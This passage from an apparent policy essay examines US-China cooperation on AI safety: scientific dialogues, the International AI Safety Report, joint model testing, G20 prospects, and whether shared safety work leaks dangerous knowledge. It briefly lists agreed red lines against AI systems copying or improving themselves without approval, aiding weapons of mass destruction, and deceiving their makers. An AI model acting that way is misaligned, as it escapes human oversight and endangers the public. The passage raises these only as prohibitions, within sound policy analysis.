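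The rivalry was evident again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, when the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The United States and nine allies also signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on AI supply chains. Asked about the declaration that day, the Chinese foreign ministry said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The leaders' meeting was warm, with a brief hug, but the disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

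Rivalry also affects how useful the experts can be. If a tester finds a flaw in a Chinese model, a politician may use the result to argue for a ban. That gives Chinese developers a reason to keep American testers away, however many there are and wherever they live.

### How scientists already work together

Scientists have stayed in contact through several channels, most of which are older than the government dialogue. These contacts have led to shared descriptions of the risks and some shared tests, but no binding commitments.

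The International AI Safety Report is the largest of these efforts. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and its advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The report mainly provides a common account of the evidence, which governments without their own specialists can use instead of relying on what companies tell them. This answers part of the expertise argument, although British and American institutions supplied some of the writers and part of the secretariat. So many governments can support the report probably because it makes no policy recommendations. Even so, Time reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition after backing the first. American researchers and companies still contributed to it.

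The United Nations has since set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, over American objections. It could do a similar job for countries that trust the UN more than a project with British staff.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together a small group of senior researchers. They began in England in October 2023 and have since been held in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have taken part or signed statements, along with Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own and deceiving its makers.

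DeepSeek's new policy on severe risks covers many of the same topics. The dialogues may be part of the reason, since the people who attend them also advise Chinese institutions. But American companies' policies contain similar lists, so the overlap doesn't prove that the dialogues had an influence.

Besides the briefing at OpenAI, Concordia AI's delegation in October 2026 met technology companies in New York and Washington, went to an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. Maxwell reports that Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted, and that Anthropic did not answer a request for comment. American researchers mainly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. A Beijing non-profit cannot promise that China would slow down,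 but Concordia AI can describe the companies' attitudes better than almost anyone. That researchers at the centre of the field had to ask about those attitudes suggests they lack this information themselves.

The visit also shows a benefit of concentration. In one trip, two people from Beijing could meet a large part of the world's safety researchers. An American group would find it much harder to do the same in China, where the work is spread over many university groups.

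Joint tests by national institutes have brought in more countries, but not China. The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first test, on Meta's Llama 3.1, in late 2024 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The third, in 2025, examined whether AI agents leak private information, help with fraud or pose hacking risks. The network that runs the tests has ten founding members. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until the end of 2025, when its members replaced "safety" in the name with measurement and evaluation.

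These exercises train small institutes to run tests, and they show whether two countries get the same result from the same model, which any agreement with inspections would require. They have found few new dangers, but that was hardly their purpose. Because the first two used models that anyone can download, CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could repeat them without joining the network or asking permission.

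**Joint papers** are the oldest link. No one seems to have published a count of safety papers with authors in both the United States and China. For AI in general, Wired found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, just under 3%, had authors at institutions in both countries. The year before, it was 134 of 4,497, also about 3%. Political tension has not stopped joint research, but very little of the field depends on it. If the same share held for safety, Silva's narrow count of 2,182 safety papers over six years would include about 60 joint papers, or ten a year. The true number could be much higher, because safety researchers have more reason than most to cooperate, or much lower, because their work is closer to subjects that governments consider sensitive.

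### The middle powers and the G20

Countries that have AI expertise but no leading company might fill some of the gap between the United States and China. They can host meetings that neither government would attend in the other's capital. Singapore did this in April 2025, when more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities, drew up a shared list of priorities for safety research. These countries can also test models themselves, as Neo Research in Singapore has done with DeepSeek's.

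The institutes of Singapore, Canada and Australia have about $20 million a year between them, less than a quarter of AISI's budget. So a coalition of middle powers would struggle to check a frontier model thoroughly without Britain or the European AI Office, and Britain itself depends on American companies for early access. Canadian and German funding for LawZero may change this in time, but it pays for one research project and not for inspections.

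Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, after the United States. The G20 has some advantages over the safety summits that began at Bletchley Park. Its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union, and leaders attend in person. Britain can also have AISI's technical staff prepare the discussions of AI safety, and few other hosts have comparable expertise.

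The main obstacle is that the G20 works by consensus. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Rubio expected AI to come up at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but a discussion there would not bind any country. If the United States still holds that position a year later, a British proposal for binding rules will fail.

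Britain would do better to pursue more modest agreements, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents or an agreed way to describe how a test was run. Neither would be a global rule in the sense that Trump objects to, and China has asked for other countries to have a larger part. A shared reporting form would also fix the worst fault of the bilateral channel, which is that it leaves out the country where an incident happens. Large countries could easily adopt such a form, but small ones would struggle to use it unless AISI or someone else trained their staff. Together, the form and the training would be a cheap way to reduce the effects of concentration without moving researchers.

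China may not see Britain as a neutral host. Britain's AISI has run at least one of its tests of Chinese models with its American counterpart, and the two governments are close allies. Singapore has better relations with both sides but is not a G20 member, although it often attends as a guest.

### Does shared safety work give away dangerous knowledge?

The serious objection to this contact is that safety research and capability research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it became the method that turned language models into useful chatbots. An American official could reasonably fear that a joint project on alignment would help Chinese companies build better products or weapons.

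Sharing tests can leak knowledge too. To find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, specialists write down which steps are hard and what a good answer looks like. They also look for the prompts and tools that get the best performance out of the model, because a test that underrates it is useless. A rival who receives this material gets a guide to the hard steps and a method for making a model better at them.

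Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues argued in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the risk of cooperation varies a great deal by topic. For each area, they asked how far cooperation could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. They concluded that shared safety protocols and methods for verifying agreements may be suitable areas for cooperation. The table applies similar questions to the kinds of work described above.

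| Shared work | What a rival might learn | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That a failure happened, and roughly how | Low, if the alert leaves out how to repeat an attack |
| Procedures for testing and release | How a careful company organises its decisions | Low |
| Ways to verify an agreement | Some details of data centres and their security | Low to moderate |
| Alignment training methods | How to make a model more reliable and so more useful | Moderate |
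| Detailed tests for hacking or biological weapons | Which tasks are hard and how to get a model through them | High |

The September deal falls mostly in the first two rows. Bessent's plan to exchange good practice on testing could fall in the last row if the two sides traded actual test questions, but they could compare methods without doing so. For example, they could agree on how many attempts a model gets and whether testers should remove its safeguards first.

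Much of the knowledge is already public. American companies publish many of their alignment methods, Chinese laboratories publish much of theirs, and both attend the same conferences. Refusing to hold a joint workshop on a published method does not keep that method secret. The objection is much stronger for unpublished work inside companies, but the channels described above rarely involve such work.

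Chinese institutions have the same worry about foreign testers. A developer that shows them where its model fails may see the results in an American report, while Washington is considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. MiniMax has offered the restricted abilities of its newest model only to approved institutions in China. If both sides keep their most capable models to themselves, outside researchers will know least about the systems that most need an agreement, and their access to those systems will matter more than where they live.
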